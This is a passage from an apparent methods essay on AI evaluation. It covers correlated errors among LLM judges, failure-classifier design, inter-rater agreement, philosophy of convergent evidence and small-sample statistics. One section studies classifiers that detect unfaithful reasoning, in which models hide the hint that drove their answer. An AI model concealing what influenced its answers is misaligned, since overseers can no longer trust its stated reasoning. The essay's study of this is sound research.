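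*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports letter preferences in larger models too. GPT-4.1 chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. But these preferences don't account for all the matching errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of 46 difficult science questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 67%. Given how often each model chose each letter when wrong, the expected rate was 31%. Tempting wrong options could explain some of these matches, and errors in the answer key could explain others. On one question, the answer key listed B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models that Ding tested chose D.

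### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using a judge model from a different company doesn't make the grading independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judge models which of two responses was better. They made ten judges by giving five small open models two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation $\rho$ of 0.206, which reduces their effective sample size, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

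$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

An "error" here is a disagreement with the dataset's label, which may itself be wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong, the strong judges disagreed with all of those, and each also made independent mistakes on another 4% of the pairs, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.48. A strong judge's errors would correlate at only about 0.10 with those of a weak judge that matches 66% of the labels. Hossain and colleagues found an average of 0.07 between strong and weak judges, so wrong labels could explain much of the agreement among the strong ones. The researchers also found that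 changing up to 10% of the labels at random hardly affected the correlation among their ten weaker judges, but those judges made many mistakes, so a few wrong labels would affect their correlation less.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the mistakes on those items, the judges saw a contradiction where the label recorded none. Random slips in labelling would not easily explain this pattern. If two teams' judges share a tendency like this, both teams may report the same weakness in the models they test.

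### The order of a classifier's tests

A judge model's explanation of why an answer is wrong can also differ from a person's. Beesetty defined Compositional Collapse as a failure in which a model identifies part of a problem but then drops or misapplies it. Twelve models attempted maths problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked each transcript for evidence of several kinds of failure, and a program gave each failure one label. The program checked for Collapse first and assigned the first kind for which there was evidence. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models.

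But half of the 1,546 failures showed evidence of more than one kind of failure, nearly always Collapse and Reasoning Drift. In Reasoning Drift, a model starts correctly and a later error spoils the rest. The program labelled these failures as Collapse only because it tested for Collapse first. When Beesetty reversed the order of the two tests, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models, all except Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge.

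Across all possible orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The lower figure counts failures with evidence of Collapse alone, while the higher one counts every failure with any evidence of Collapse.

The base rate in the $1/p$ rule therefore depends on the classifier as well as the models. Suppose two teams use the original program and both find that Collapse ranks first. All twelve of Beesetty's models gave that result, so $p$ is close to 1 and the match is almost no evidence for a shared cause. With the two tests reversed, Collapse ranked first for only one model in twelve, so the same match could favour a shared cause by up to about 12 to 1. To judge a match, an evaluator should measure the base rate with the same classifier the two studies used.

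Allowing several labels for each failure avoids the problem of order but changes what the percentages mean. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, reports each category's share of all labels. If an agent drops a condition in all ten failed runs and makes one other error in each, dropped conditions make up 50% of the labels but occur in 100% of the runs. Another study could report either number for the same behaviour.

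### Whether people can apply the categories

Beesetty also asked native speakers of the eleven languages to read 179 transcripts. These readers agreed almost perfectly with the judge model about which answers were correct, with a kappa of 0.932. On the 142 answers that the readers considered wrong, kappa for Collapse was only 0.093. The judge found Collapse in 94 of these answers and the readers found it in 52, but both found it in only 38.

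Faulty translations explain part of the judge's excess. In two problems, the English text says that each of one man's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese versions leave out the spots. The reference answer is 89%, while the translated text supports 11%. All twelve models failed these problems in both languages, which could easily look like a shared weakness. The judge labelled 27 of 32 such failures as Collapse, while two separate groups of human readers gave that label to four and eight.

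Outside the part of the test that contained these two problems, the judge reported Collapse 1.17 times as often as the first group of readers, down from 1.81 times overall. But kappa rose only to 0.18, so the judge and the readers still mostly disagreed about which individual failures were Collapse.

The category was clear enough for human readers to apply fairly consistently. The second group of native speakers agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 answers where both gave a definite verdict. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions that the human readers had used, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the answers where a comparison was possible. The original prompt had used a broader definition and asked the judge to search for every kind of failure, whereas the readers answered a single yes-or-no question and had an example.

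So people can apply this category fairly consistently, and a judge model can too with suitable instructions. But both groups of readers had the same definition and example, and some of their agreement may also come from that. Beesetty acknowledges that a different example might have given a different result.

Agreement has been higher for other categories. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two people sorted 30 grading mistakes into seven categories and agreed on 29, which the paper attributes to definitions based on concrete, observable behaviour. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gives kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 between a person's and a language model's labels for failures in two sets of reports. Categories can therefore be reliable enough to compare, but a successful check of one list and prompt doesn't show that a different list or prompt would be reliable.

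### One name for two failures

Two teams may be counting different things even when each applies its own definition consistently. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that doesn't acknowledge what influenced the model's answer. Twelve models answered questions with hints that pointed to a wrong option. Young collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, and had several classifiers judge whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

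One classifier searched for phrases that mention the hint and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three judge models. It labeled 82.6% of the cases faithful. Another, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, and labeled 69.7% faithful.

The gap was widest for hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion. A model might write that a professor suggested B, then work through the problem and say it also arrives at B. The first classifier counts this as faithful because the model mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful because the model presents the answer as its own conclusion. For these hints, the first classifier put the rate of unfaithful reasoning at 2.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 put it at 46.1%, with a kappa of 0.06. The first classifier alone called 883 cases faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone called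 two faithful.

The choice of classifier also affected comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve for faithfulness with one classifier and seventh with the other. Young considers both classifiers' definitions of faithfulness defensible. But if one study labels reasoning unfaithful when it never mentions a hint, and another does so when it mentions the hint without acknowledging its influence, their agreement that "unfaithful reasoning" is common provides little evidence of a shared cause.

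The word "collapse" causes similar trouble. Beesetty points out that another paper uses "Composition Collapse" to mean a model's failure to combine two facts it knows. "Cross-lingual Collapse" means that a model's reasoning reverts to the main language of its training data. Neither is the same as noticing a condition and then dropping it.

Two teams can also give the same failure different names. In the invented parking question, the model ignores a price change it had noted, and Team A calls this a dropped condition. Another team could reasonably call it Reasoning Drift, because the model starts correctly and a later error makes the total wrong. Someone who compared only the teams' category lists would miss the match, so each team should label some of the other's transcripts using a shared written definition.

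## Whether agreement counts for more when the methods differ

Agreement between different methods is often especially good evidence, as many scientists and philosophers believe, but it can be weaker evidence than repeating one method. Its appeal is that a shared grader or answer key can make two evaluations agree, and comparing evaluations that share neither guards against this. A failure found in both a maths test and records of agents at work seems harder to dismiss than one found in two similar maths tests.

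### The argument from coincidence

Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that we don't really see through a microscope. We can check what binoculars show by walking closer, but nobody can see a blood platelet with the naked eye. Hacking replies that microscopists can compare instruments. Small spots in platelets, called dense bodies, appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two microscopes work by what he calls "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", so it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same spots by mistake.

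Wimsatt (1981) generalized the idea in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. He calls a thing robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. The more ways there are, the less likely they are all to be wrong at once. The same argument can be applied to two evaluations.

1. The two methods have different sources of error.
2. Methods with different sources of error are unlikely to make the same mistake.
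3. Both methods gave the same result.
4. So the result is probably correct.

Most of the dispute is about step 2, because methods can have different sources of error and still tend to go wrong together.

The most famous success of this kind of argument is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Castellani recounts in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* that thirteen procedures gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought such agreement would be miraculous if matter were not made of atoms and molecules. Perrin's methods agreed on a number that could have had almost any value. Two evaluations could much more easily agree by chance on which of six kinds of failure is most common, however different their methods are.

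### Different parts and independent errors

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two kinds of independence. Methods have ontic independence if they rest on different materials, assumptions or theories, as Hacking's microscopes do. Results have conditional probabilistic independence if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the other. For example, newspaper and radio reports of the same baseball game usually agree because both depend on the score. But for someone who already knows the score, a misprint in the newspaper is no reason to expect an error on the radio.

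If two results are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Building the methods from different parts doesn't guarantee that independence. In Stegenga and Menon's example, a detective has a list of suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while each figure is 40% among the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

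Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived. The clues were also never independent, since hair colour and blood type are connected among these suspects. But the detective could learn this only from the list of suspects, not by studying how laboratories test hair and blood.

The laboratory tests in the La Jolla case make no errors, but methods with different parts can make errors on the same task. If a task is ambiguous, a program that compares answers with a key and a person who reads transcripts may both count a reasonable response as a failure, even though they have nothing physically in common. Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula for programs developed by different methods also applies here, with the graders' errors in place of the programs' failures.

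A formula in Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, covers all these cases. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the two results and $H$ the hypothesis. Then

$$\frac{P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid \text{not } H)} = L_1 \times L_2 \times \frac{T_H}{T_{\text{not } H}}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the likelihood ratios of the separate results. $T_H$ is the probability of getting both results if $H$ is true, divided by what it would be if they were independent, and $T_{\text{not } H}$ is the same for when $H$ is false. In the La Jolla case, each clue has a ratio of 1.5, $T_H$ is 0.56 and $T_{\text{not } H}$ is 2.5, so the combined ratio is 0.5. Agreement is worth most when the hypothesis would make the two results go together and nothing else would.

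Dethier uses the formula to defend arguments from agreement. Because the formula doesn't depend on where the results came from, he argues that agreement among scientific models, such as climate simulations, counts by the same rule as agreement among experiments. Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, reach a similar conclusion about two simulations of financial markets. One treats traders like particles in a fluid and the other like a population under natural selection, but both reproduce several statistical features of real prices. In both, the traders differ from one another, and Casini and Landes argue that the agreement can support the hypothesis that such differences are necessary for those features. They also find cases in which repeating a method confirms a hypothesis more than varying it does.

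### Two unreliable instruments

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, show how repeating the same method can provide stronger evidence than using different ones. Suppose we don't know whether an instrument works, such as a judge model that checks transcripts for dropped conditions. With probability $r$ it is fully reliable, meaning it gives a positive result exactly when the thing it tests for is present. Otherwise it is useless and gives a positive result with probability $a$ whether or not that thing is present.

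In the simplest case, the thing tested for is present exactly when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is true, one instrument gives a positive result with probability $r + a(1-r)$. If the hypothesis is false, only a useless instrument can give one, with probability $a(1-r)$. Two positives from separate instruments therefore have a likelihood ratio of

$$\left(\frac{r + a(1-r)}{a(1-r)}\right)^2$$

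If both positives come from one instrument, it is either reliable both times or useless both times, and the ratio is

$$\frac{r + a^2(1-r)}{a^2(1-r)}$$

| $r$ | $a$ | Two separate instruments | One instrument used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 12.25 | 26 |

When $r$ and $a$ are both 0.5, agreement between separate instruments is stronger evidence than agreement from one instrument used twice, as one would expect. But when $r$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 0.1, the repeated instrument gives evidence more than twice as strong as separate instruments do.

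The order reverses because the second positive is also evidence about the instrument. When $a$ is 0.1, a useless instrument gives two positives in a row only 1% of the time, so two positives are a good sign that the instrument works. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, the probability that the instrument is reliable rises from 20% to 56% after one positive, and to 93% after a second from the same instrument. If the second positive comes from another instrument, each is only 66% likely to be reliable. When $a$ is 0.5, a useless instrument gives two positives in a row 25% of the time, so a second positive from the same instrument is much weaker evidence that it works.

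Dethier's formula gives the same results. With $r$ at 0.2 and $a$ at 0.1, using one instrument gives a $T_H$ of 2.65 and a $T_{\text{not } H}$ of 1.25, so the likelihood ratio is 26, compared with 12.25 for separate instruments. With both parameters at 0.5, the values are 1.11 and 2, and the likelihood ratio is 5, compared with 9 for separate instruments. Separate instruments are better when $2(1-a)(1-r)$ is less than 1. Bovens and Hartmann prove that the same condition applies when the instruments test for something that is only an imperfect sign of the hypothesis. In one such case, two positives from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 80%, compared with 77% for two instruments.

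The model assumes that a useless instrument gives random results. Claveau criticises this assumption in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, and Claveau and Grenier replace it in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. In their model, an unreliable source either always gives a positive result, with probability $a$, or never does. A second positive from the same source about the same thing then adds nothing. In the two cases above, two positives from one source have likelihood ratios of only 3 and 3.5, the same as a single positive, while two positives from separate sources still have ratios of 9 and 12.25.

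The right assumption for an AI evaluation depends on what might be wrong with it. If a judge model guesses when it can't understand a transcript, its labels should change between runs, so consistent labels are evidence that it isn't guessing. But if its instructions define dropped conditions too broadly, it will apply the same bad definition on every run. Beesetty's judge had this kind of problem. It found Compositional Collapse far more often than human readers did, and running it again would have done little to reveal the fault.

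### When testing something new lowers confidence

The variety-of-evidence thesis is that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau and Grenier's change restores the thesis when the choice is between one source and two fully independent ones. Evidence can also vary in what it is about. For example, a general weakness in a language model might affect both its maths and its handling of refunds, and we could test either or both. When evidence varies in this way, the thesis can fail even with biased sources.

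One of their numerical examples can be applied to a judge model. Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model has a general weakness at keeping track of conditions, with a prior probability of 50%. A model with the weakness drops conditions in any given kind of task 33% of the time, and a model without it does so 1% of the time. The judge is 75% likely to be reliable and about 8% likely to be biased towards finding dropped conditions everywhere. If it is neither, it never finds any.

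If the judge reports dropped conditions in the maths answers, the probability of a general weakness rises to 79%. It stays there if the judge rechecks the same answers and reports them again, but falls to 67% if the judge then reports them in refund tasks too. A model with the weakness would drop conditions in both kinds of task only 11% of the time, whereas a judge biased towards reporting dropped conditions would report them in both every time. The probability that the judge has this bias rises from 8% to 39% after the maths result and to 67% after the refund result.

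Even with two independent judges, testing two different consequences of a hypothesis can provide weaker evidence than testing the same one twice. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, two positive results about the same consequence raise the probability of the hypothesis to 85%, while positive results about two different consequences raise it only to 79%. Each consequence is rare even when the hypothesis is true but almost never occurs when it is false, so having two judges confirm one consequence is more useful than having one uncertain report of each.

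Most real evidence is only partly independent. For example, two evaluations may use different graders that learned from similar text. Claveau had earlier found that greater independence between sources could weaken confirmation only if each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier find that when the sources test different consequences, this can happen even if the sources are probably reliable. They also calculate that in about 28% of the parameter combinations they considered, making the consequences slightly more independent doesn't strengthen confirmation. Because that is a share of possible settings, it doesn't measure how often the thesis fails in practice. They conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

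### The mesosome

In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside *Bacillus* bacteria. According to Stegenga and Menon, Fitz-James named it the mesosome in 1960 and supported it with several kinds of evidence. He preserved bacteria by more than one technique, observed mesosomes with light and electron microscopes, and claimed that a special stain showed them in living bacteria. Other researchers purified mesosomes from several species and spent years trying to work out their function.

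Most biologists eventually concluded that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because new ways of preserving bacteria became available. Stegenga and Menon think the agreement between methods had been misleading because Fitz-James's evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. Two microscopes can work by unrelated physics and still show the same damage if it occurred before imaging. Stegenga and Menon don't explain how this applies to the living bacteria, so the shared preparation may not fully account for the agreement.

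Philosophers disagree about whether agreement between methods settled the question. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that supporters of mesosomes cited the results that agreed and explained away the others by pointing to differences in experimental set-up. If researchers can do that, agreement has little power to settle a dispute. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* asks researchers to analyse and explain results that disagree, but they can favour an explanation because it suits their view.

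Sylvia Culp replied in 1995 that agreement did help, because the larger body of agreeing results came to support the view that mesosomes were artefacts. She thought arguments from agreement were compelling only if researchers did not interpret the raw data from every technique with the same theoretical assumptions. In 1999 Robert Hudson argued that agreement had mattered less than Culp thought, because biologists gave more weight to a single method they considered more reliable than to the number of methods that agreed.

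The historical dispute is hard to settle from the outcome alone, because a better preparation technique could have persuaded biologists either by itself or by adding to a body of agreeing results. On either account, changing how the bacteria were prepared would have helped more than adding another microscope. If Team A and Team B share a definition of "drops a stated condition" that is too broad, both will overcount these failures, just as two microscopes will both show a badly preserved cell.

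A shared step doesn't show that the conclusion is false. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could permanently change one type of bacterium into another. Critics objected that all six depended on the same purified sample, which might have contained up to 5% protein undetected. The objection was reasonable, but the substance was DNA. Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption is harmless if it is well enough established. For two evaluations, relying on the same untested judge is therefore a much bigger problem than relying on ordinary arithmetic.

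### Did both methods find the same failure?

Different methods are less likely to share an artefact, but it is also harder to tell whether they measured the same thing. Team A's model notes the higher parking rate and then ignores it. Team B's agent refunds one item too many. It may likewise have noted the customer's restriction and then ignored it, but it may instead have misread the message, or the software that runs it may have cut the message short. Team B could be counting several different failures under the same label, some of them unrelated to Team A's.

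Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, recommends a check that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described in 1959. They required discriminant validation as well as agreement, meaning that methods should not agree when what they are supposed to measure is absent. Staley imagines a particle detector so noisy that it gives a signal half the time with no particle present. Its agreement with a good detector is poor evidence, even if the two use different technology. By the ordinary likelihood calculation, its signal can at most double the odds that a particle was there.

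Evaluators could apply this check by giving both methods transcripts in which careful readers have found no dropped conditions. If both methods report dropped conditions anyway, their agreement about other transcripts means little. Evaluators could also run both methods on a dozen models. If the two methods measure the same failure, the models that drop the most conditions in maths should tend to drop the most in agent tasks. The two sets of scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for an unrelated failure, such as inventing file names. Otherwise, both methods may be measuring how weak each model is in general.

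More variety in methods isn't always better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two evaluations with similar methods have a 95% chance of measuring the same failure and a 30% chance of sharing an artefact that produces their agreement. If the two are independent, the chance that the agreement reflects one real kind of failure is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%. Now suppose that with very different methods the chance of a shared artefact falls to 5%, but the chance of measuring the same failure falls to 60%. The chance that the agreement reflects one real kind of failure is then 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%.

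If the teams label each other's transcripts using one written definition, the chance that they are measuring the same failure might rise to 85%. Because the definition is shared, the risk of a shared artefact might also rise, to 10%, but the combined probability would still be 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%. Sharing a definition that both teams have checked is probably worth the added risk.

Different methods also provide what Staley calls security. A claim is more secure if it would survive the failure of one of the assumptions behind it. If someone finds that Team A's answer key is wrong, Team B's transcripts may still show that models drop conditions. If both studies had used the same key, the error would undermine both. This benefit requires Team B's evidence to be good enough by itself, but it doesn't require the methods to be perfectly independent.

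### Whether a real failure has one cause

Even if all these checks go well and two different methods really have found the same kind of failure, its cause remains open. Salmon imagined several witnesses near a crime who all report the same taxi licence number. If the number has six random letters or digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, so lucky guesses can't explain the agreement. But Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, points out that the driver might have a trick plate that displays a false number. The witnesses' agreement is excellent evidence of what the plate displayed, but much weaker evidence of why it displayed that number.

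Hudson goes further and rejects arguments from agreement altogether. One of his objections is that if results only had to be conditionally independent, we could reach near certainty by repeating almost the same procedure. But such repetitions usually aren't conditionally independent. In Bovens and Hartmann's model with $r$ and $a$ both at 0.5, an instrument gives a positive result 25% of the time when the hypothesis is false. After one false positive, we would know that the instrument was useless, and the chance of another would be 50%. Hudson traces the problem to common causes that have nothing to do with the truth of the claim, which is a good reason to ask what the methods share, but not to give agreement no weight.

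A calculation can separate the evidence that a failure is real from the evidence that it has one cause. Suppose that, before either study, there is a 20% chance that both models drop conditions because of a shared cause, a 30% chance that both do so from separate causes, and a 50% chance that neither does. (This leaves out the case where only one does.) The two teams use separate instruments, each with $r$ and $a$ at 0.5. The chance that both teams report the failure is then 56.25% if both models have it and 6.25% if neither does.

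| Hypothesis | Before the studies | After both report the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both models have it, from a shared cause | 20% | 36% |
| Both models have it, from separate causes | 30% | 54% |
| Neither model has it | 50% | 10% |

The probability that the failure is real rises from 50% to 90%. The probability of a shared cause also rises, from 20% to 36%, but only because artefacts have become less likely. The odds of a shared cause against separate causes stay at 2 to 3. Even perfectly reliable methods could raise the probability of a shared cause only to 40%, because they would detect the failure equally well whatever its cause.

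The 30% for separate causes already reflects the failure's base rate, which doesn't depend on how similar the two teams' methods were. More kinds of test might have confirmed Claude Code's 2026 decline sooner, but the decline would still have had three causes.

But agreement between different methods can change which shared cause is most plausible. If the two models learned from the same badly written maths solutions, we would expect them to drop conditions in maths but would have little reason to expect the same in refund tasks. Finding the failure in both places makes this narrow cause less likely and a broader one, such as training that rewards short answers, more likely. It also makes separate causes more likely, since the refund failures may come from something that doesn't affect maths.

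Hudson's alternative to arguments from agreement is more useful here. He thinks researchers should use different methods to find different properties that fit together, as a sweet taste, a whitish interior and a crunchy texture all suggest an apple. If a reward for short answers explains both teams' results, Team A should find that its model writes out less of its working on the questions where it drops a condition, and Team B should find that its agent skips checks it would otherwise make. If the causes were separate, there would be no particular reason to expect both findings, so together they would be better evidence that the reward is responsible than another study reporting dropped conditions.

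## How little two small samples can show

Team A labelled 6 of its 12 failures as dropped conditions, and Team B labelled 5 of its 10. Both shares are 50%, but with so few cases, each is only a rough estimate of the true share, which is the share the team would find if it kept collecting failures in the same way indefinitely.

A 95% confidence interval shows how rough. It comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true share in about 95% of repeated studies. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ failures, Wilson's interval is

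$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$. This gives 25% to 75% for Team A and 24% to 76% for Team B. In either study, dropped conditions could really be a quarter of the failures or three quarters of them.

Many evaluators use a simpler interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated evaluations with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It does worst when a count is zero. If none of Team B's ten failures involved an invented file name, the simple interval would run from 0% to 0%, as though such failures were impossible,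 while Wilson's would run from 0% to 28%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for a single rate, and Bayesian intervals for small-sample comparisons between models.

### Belief in the law of small numbers

People tend to expect small samples to resemble the population more closely than they do. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1982) asked psychologists at two professional meetings to consider an experiment on 20 subjects that had given a significant result, with $z = 2.23$. They asked how likely a further group of 10 subjects would be to give a significant result by itself, on a one-tailed test.

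The median answer was 0.85, but the correct answer is slightly less than 0.5. Even if the effect is as large as it looked, a group half the size will give a $z$ of 2.23/√2, or 1.58, on average, below the 1.645 that the test requires. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found a similar bias in people who were paid for good answers. These participants overestimated how often a few coin flips would split evenly, and underestimated how often a large number would come close to an even split.

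If the true share of dropped conditions were exactly 50% for both teams, samples of 12 and 10 would give identical shares less than 6% of the time and shares at least 20 percentage points apart 36% of the time. So the exact match between the teams is partly luck even if the true shares are equal. A result of 3 out of 10 from Team B would have been little reason to think the true shares differed.

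### No significant difference

The lack of a significant difference between the two shares doesn't show that they are the same. A significance test only measures how surprising the data would be if the shares were equal, and with so few cases, hardly any result would be surprising enough. Given Team A's 6 of 12, Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small counts) would find a significant difference only if Team B had dropped conditions in none or all of its ten failures. Even 9 of 10 would give a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

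If the true shares were 30% and 70%, studies of this size would miss the difference about 61% of the time. Each team would need about 93 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, does this kind of calculation for evaluators planning a study.

Anyone claiming that the shares are the same should first say how close is close enough, then check whether the data rule out larger differences. Here the 95% interval for the difference runs from −36 to +36 percentage points. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a probability of only about 40% that the true shares are within ten points of each other. If both observed shares stayed at 50%, each team would need about 190 failures for the interval to exclude differences of more than ten points.

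### One common share or two

The Bayes factor measures evidence for sameness directly. It is the ratio of the likelihoods under the two hypotheses, each averaged over the possible values of anything that hypothesis leaves unknown, such as the true share.

1. Suppose the two shares are unrelated, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Every count from 0 to 12 is then equally likely for Team A, and every count from 0 to 10 for Team B. The probability of the observed counts is 1/13 × 1/11, or 0.0070.
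2. Suppose instead that there is one common share, again equally likely to be anything. Every total from 0 to 22 is then equally likely, so a total of 11 has a probability of 1/23.
3. Given that total, the probability that six of the 11 dropped conditions are among Team A's 12 failures is

$$\binom{12}{6}\binom{10}{5} \bigg/ \binom{22}{11} = 0.330$$

The probability of the observed counts with a common share is therefore 0.330/23, or 0.0144, and the Bayes factor is about 2 to 1 in favour of a common share. That would raise a 50% probability of a common share to 67%. If Team B had found 7 of 10, the data would still favour a common share by 1.4 to 1, so it matters very little that the match is exact.

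Ten times as many cases at the same shares (60 of 120 and 50 of 100) would give a Bayes factor of about 6 to 1 in favor of a common share, and a hundred times as many would give about 19 to 1. Evidence for a common share builds up slowly because unrelated shares that happen to be very close would produce similar results.

The result also depends on what we assume about the shares beforehand. With six categories, it's odd to expect each to average half of the failures. If we treat every way of dividing the failures among the six as equally likely, each category's average share is one sixth. Two unrelated shares near 50% are then a bigger coincidence, and the Bayes factor for the teams' data rises to about 4 to 1.

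For rare events the choice can matter much more. In an example from Statistics Views' *Layman's abstract for Statistics in Medicine article on a puzzle of proportions*, a control group and a treatment group each have 10 recoveries among 1,000 patients. The method above favours a common rate by 89 to 1, compared with 18 to 1 when each group has 500 recoveries, because it assumes that two unrelated rates would rarely both be near 1%. The underlying paper, *A puzzle of proportions* (2022), shows that another Bayesian test, based on logistic regression, can lead to the opposite conclusion. An evaluator who knows that a failure is rare in most models should include this in the calculation instead of treating two low rates as a remarkable coincidence.

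Even a firmly established common share would say little about causes. Suppose a shared cause would give the two studies a common share 60% of the time, because the tasks differ, and separate causes would do so 40% of the time, because many models drop conditions about equally often. Otherwise the shares are unrelated. The Bayes factor of 2 to 1 for a common share then becomes a likelihood ratio for a shared cause of

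$$\frac{0.6 \times 2.05 + 0.4}{0.4 \times 2.05 + 0.6} \approx 1.15$$

Ten times as many cases would raise it to 1.33, and no amount of data could raise it above 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

Despite the matching shares, the models could differ tenfold in how often they drop conditions. This would be the case if Team A's 12 failures came from 240 trials and Team B's 10 came from 20.

### Kappa with few errors

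Measures of agreement need even more data, since they depend heavily on the few tasks that a model fails. In the example where two models each fail six of 20 tasks and share four of those failures, kappa is 0.52. It would be 0.29 with three shared failures and 0.76 with five. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.93 around the 0.52, and the formula's accuracy is doubtful with only 20 tasks.

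The problem gets worse as models improve. If each model fails only one of the 20 tasks, kappa is 1 when they fail the same task and −0.05 when they fail different ones. If only one model makes errors, kappa is 0 no matter how many it makes. If neither makes any, the formula divides by zero.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, worked out how many trials are enough. They proved that when two systems are equally accurate, kappa equals the probability of copying in a simple model where the second system either copies the first's result or answers independently. If one system copied 52% of its right-or-wrong results from the other, kappa would therefore be 0.52. But hard tasks can produce the same kappa even when neither system copied anything.

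The researchers used the copying model to simulate pairs of systems with a true kappa of 0.5. Even with 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per system, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They also reanalysed a comparison of 52 image-recognition models with people. Every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking, but people still agreed more with one another than with the models. An evaluation with 20 tasks might reveal a very large difference in agreement, but it can't rank pairs of models.

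### How many independent cases there are

All these calculations count each failure as a separate observation. But Team A's 12 failures could come from three problems, each worded four ways. If the model drops a condition in one version, it will probably drop it in the others, so four versions of one problem are weaker evidence than four unrelated problems would be.

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this resemblance. It is 1 if all the results in a group are the same, and 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups. Hossain and colleagues' formula for the effective sample size treats all their judges as one group. With several groups of $m$ cases each, it becomes

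$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Even a small correlation between results within a group can greatly reduce the effective sample size when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that with 25 prompts per group and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

For versions of one maths problem, $\rho$ can be much higher. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small maths model on problems generated from templates and found a $\rho$ of about 0.74 for right and wrong answers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points between draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, this rose to 9.24 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, so they contained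 the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% of the time with ten.

If the kinds of failure in Team A's study are as similar between versions as the answers were in Qiu's study, its 12 failures carry about as much information as 3.7 independent ones. The 95% interval for the share of dropped conditions then widens to about 14–86%.

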